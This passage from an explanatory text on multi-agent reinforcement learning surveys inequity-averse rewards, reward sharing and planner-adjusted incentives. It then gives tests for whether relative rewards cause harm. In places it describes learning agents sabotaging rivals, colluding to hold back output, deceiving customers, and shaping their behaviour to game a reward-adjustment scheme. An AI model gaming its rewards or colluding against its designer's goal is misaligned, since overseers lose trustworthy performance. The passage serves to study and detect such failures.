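A designer can also leave the comparison in place and change its sign, so that agents gain when others do well. Group pay does this for people. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, tried it on learning programs with a formula that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999 to describe people who dislike inequality:

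Uᵢ = rᵢ − v × (average shortfall behind others) − w × (average lead over others).

Here rᵢ is the agent's own result. Hughes and colleagues loosely describe v as the strength of envy and w as the strength of guilt. Only guilt makes an agent value others' results. The formula is equivalent to a comparison weight α of v/(1 + v) for an agent behind everyone else and −w/(1 − w) for an agent ahead of everyone. Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with v = 5 and w = 0.05, which correspond to weights of 0.83 and −0.05.

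The experiments used Cleanup and Harvest, the games in which Wang, Hughes and colleagues evolved rewards. In Cleanup, groups of five agents with guilt learned to cooperate, with two agents regularly cleaning the water, while envy didn't help. In Harvest, guilt helped only a little. Envy helped much more, even when just one of the five agents had it, because that agent fined the others when they picked too many apples.

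Under the formula, an envious agent can gain by fining others. If all four others are ahead of it, and it gives up 1 point to impose a 50-point fine on one that is well ahead, its average shortfall drops by 11.5 points. With v = 5, its reward rises by 57.5 − 1 = 56.5, while the group loses 51 points. The fines in this game wasted many points, but they also deterred overpicking, so the group still did better than with selfish agents.

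A second experiment removed any such benefit. Two agents were in separate rooms, and the one with fewer apples could press a button to take away the other's uneaten apples, but would not receive any itself. Selfish agents had no reason to press the button, but envious agents pressed it, so the motive that had protected the orchard in Harvest only did harm here.

Guilt has a different weakness, in that selfish agents can exploit it. Hughes and colleagues found that guilt led to cooperation only if most of the group had it. A designer can ensure this if they control every agent, but not if their agents also meet agents they don't control.

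Other researchers varied how much agents care about one another. In psychology, a person's social value orientation is how they prefer to divide results between themselves and others. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) lists competitive people, who want the largest lead over others, along with selfish, prosocial and altruistic ones. For a learning agent, the orientation is a target division of rewards between itself and others, built into its own reward.

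In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (2020), McKee, Gemp and colleagues trained populations of agents in two games where the agents' interests partly conflict. Agents tended to learn more general and more successful behaviour when members of their population gave different weights to others' results than when all gave the same weight. This is a reason to vary the weights, but it doesn't establish which mixture a designer should choose.

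### Adjusting rewards that agents already have

Often the agents already have rewards, and the designer can only modify them. In a 2023 workshop paper, *Auto-Aligning Multiagent Incentives with Global Objectives*, Kwon, Agapiou and colleagues let agents pass shares of their rewards or penalties to one another, and adjusted the shares during training to serve a separate goal.

In the simplest example, each of two players chooses a number between 0 and 1. Player 1's cost is x₁² + (1 − x₂)², and player 2's is x₂² + (1 − x₁)², so choosing a higher number raises a player's own cost and lowers the other's. Players who care only about their own costs choose 0, and each bears a cost of 1. If each player instead bears half of both costs, both choose 0.5 and each bears a cost of 0.5.

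Sharing costs can't produce every outcome. Suppose player 1 keeps a fraction s₁ of its own cost, player 2 keeps s₂, and each passes the rest to the other. Player 1 then chooses (1 − s₂)/(1 + s₁ − s₂), which is at most 0.5 when s₁ + s₂ is at least 1. The same condition determines whether player 2 chooses at most 0.5, so a designer can't get one player to choose 0.8 and the other 0.2. Kwon and colleagues prove that every outcome becomes possible if the players may also discard part of their costs.

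Sharing is useless once the rewards are fully relative. The robots' scores are x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁, so any mixture of the two is a multiple of x₁ − x₂ and never contains the total number of parcels. The owner has to share the raw counts instead. Similarly, Kwon and colleagues prove that in a simple zero-sum game, no way of sharing that keeps total cost constant moves the players towards equilibrium. Sharing also does nothing in a fully cooperative game, because all the rewards are already the same.

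The method was also tested on a seven-player version of Cleanup. When the goal combined the group's total with equality, the agents collected about as much as agents rewarded only for the group's total, and shared it far more equally. This seems to be because they took turns cleaning. The same agents did best on average with unfamiliar partners. But these results come from three training runs, and in other tests the method advanced the designer's goal but left individual agents worse off.

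In *Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) have a central planner make the adjustment. The planner learns how the rewards it gives change what the agents learn. In one of their games, an agent earns 10 points by leaving through a door, but only if other agents pull a lever, and each agent that pulls it loses 1 point. The planner has to learn to give each lever-puller slightly more than 1 point.

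When a scheme adjusts rewards in response to behaviour, agents can change their behaviour to influence the adjustment. An agent that expects a larger reward after refusing to pull the lever has a reason to refuse, much as the robot whose reward depends on its own past has a reason to hold back.

### Three checks for an existing system

For agents already running on relative rewards, the most direct way to test whether the comparison does harm is to vary its weight, α, and measure how well the agents meet the designer's goal at each value. If performance on that goal falls as α rises, the agents are probably giving up some of their own results to hurt one another. If it improves, the comparison may be filtering out luck, or the agents' rivalry may benefit the designer, as competition between firms benefits buyers. If nothing changes, the agents may be unable to affect one another or may not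 have found out how.

The designer should train new agents at each weight, because a blockade can continue at a weight too low to have started it. A result that does not change with the weight also means little if the total is fixed, as it was when the simulated customers had to buy one of two products.

A second test blocks the ways agents can affect one another without changing the reward formula. Together, the two tests distinguish deliberate from accidental harm. The expected totals for the warehouse are as follows.

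| Where the robots work | Parcels an hour at α = 0 | Parcels an hour at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The same aisles | 200 | 130 |
| Separate buildings with the same orders | 200 | 200 |

The loss of 70 parcels occurs only when the robots share aisles and their rewards depend on a comparison, so the cause is their ability to harm rivals. If the robots in the same aisles had moved only 180 parcels at α = 0, the missing 20 would be due to ordinary congestion, which changing the comparison would not fix. If output fell when the owner separated the robots, they must have been helping each other. If agents kept deceiving customers after the designer separated them and set α to zero, the designer should look for the cause in the measure of success rather than the comparison.

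Stopping robots from sharing an aisle prevents sabotage, while stopping them from communicating or seeing one another's results makes it harder for them to agree to slack. The fruit pickers, for example, held back only when they could see each other. If output rises after the designer cuts off communication, collusion was probably keeping it low.

The last test scores the agents on a standard from outside the group, such as the number of parcels delivered undamaged or the share of answers that are correct. An agent whose rank rises while its outside score falls is winning in a way that doesn't help the designer. If every agent's outside score rises while win rates stay at one half, the agents are improving even though their win rates don't show it. If outside scores stay flat while the agents work harder, their efforts may be cancelling out.

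An outside standard is no longer independent once agents train on it or the designer uses it to select agents. It can also miss failures that nobody has thought to look for, as happened with KataGo, whose strong results against ordinary opponents did not reveal its weaknesses. If an agent will face opponents, the designer should therefore also train a new attacker against the finished agent and measure how often the attacker wins. For other agents, the designer can get the fairest reading by holding back some of the outside measurements until training is over. These measurements should cover results, not conduct, since politeness was a poor guide to accuracy in the language-model debates with a fair judge.
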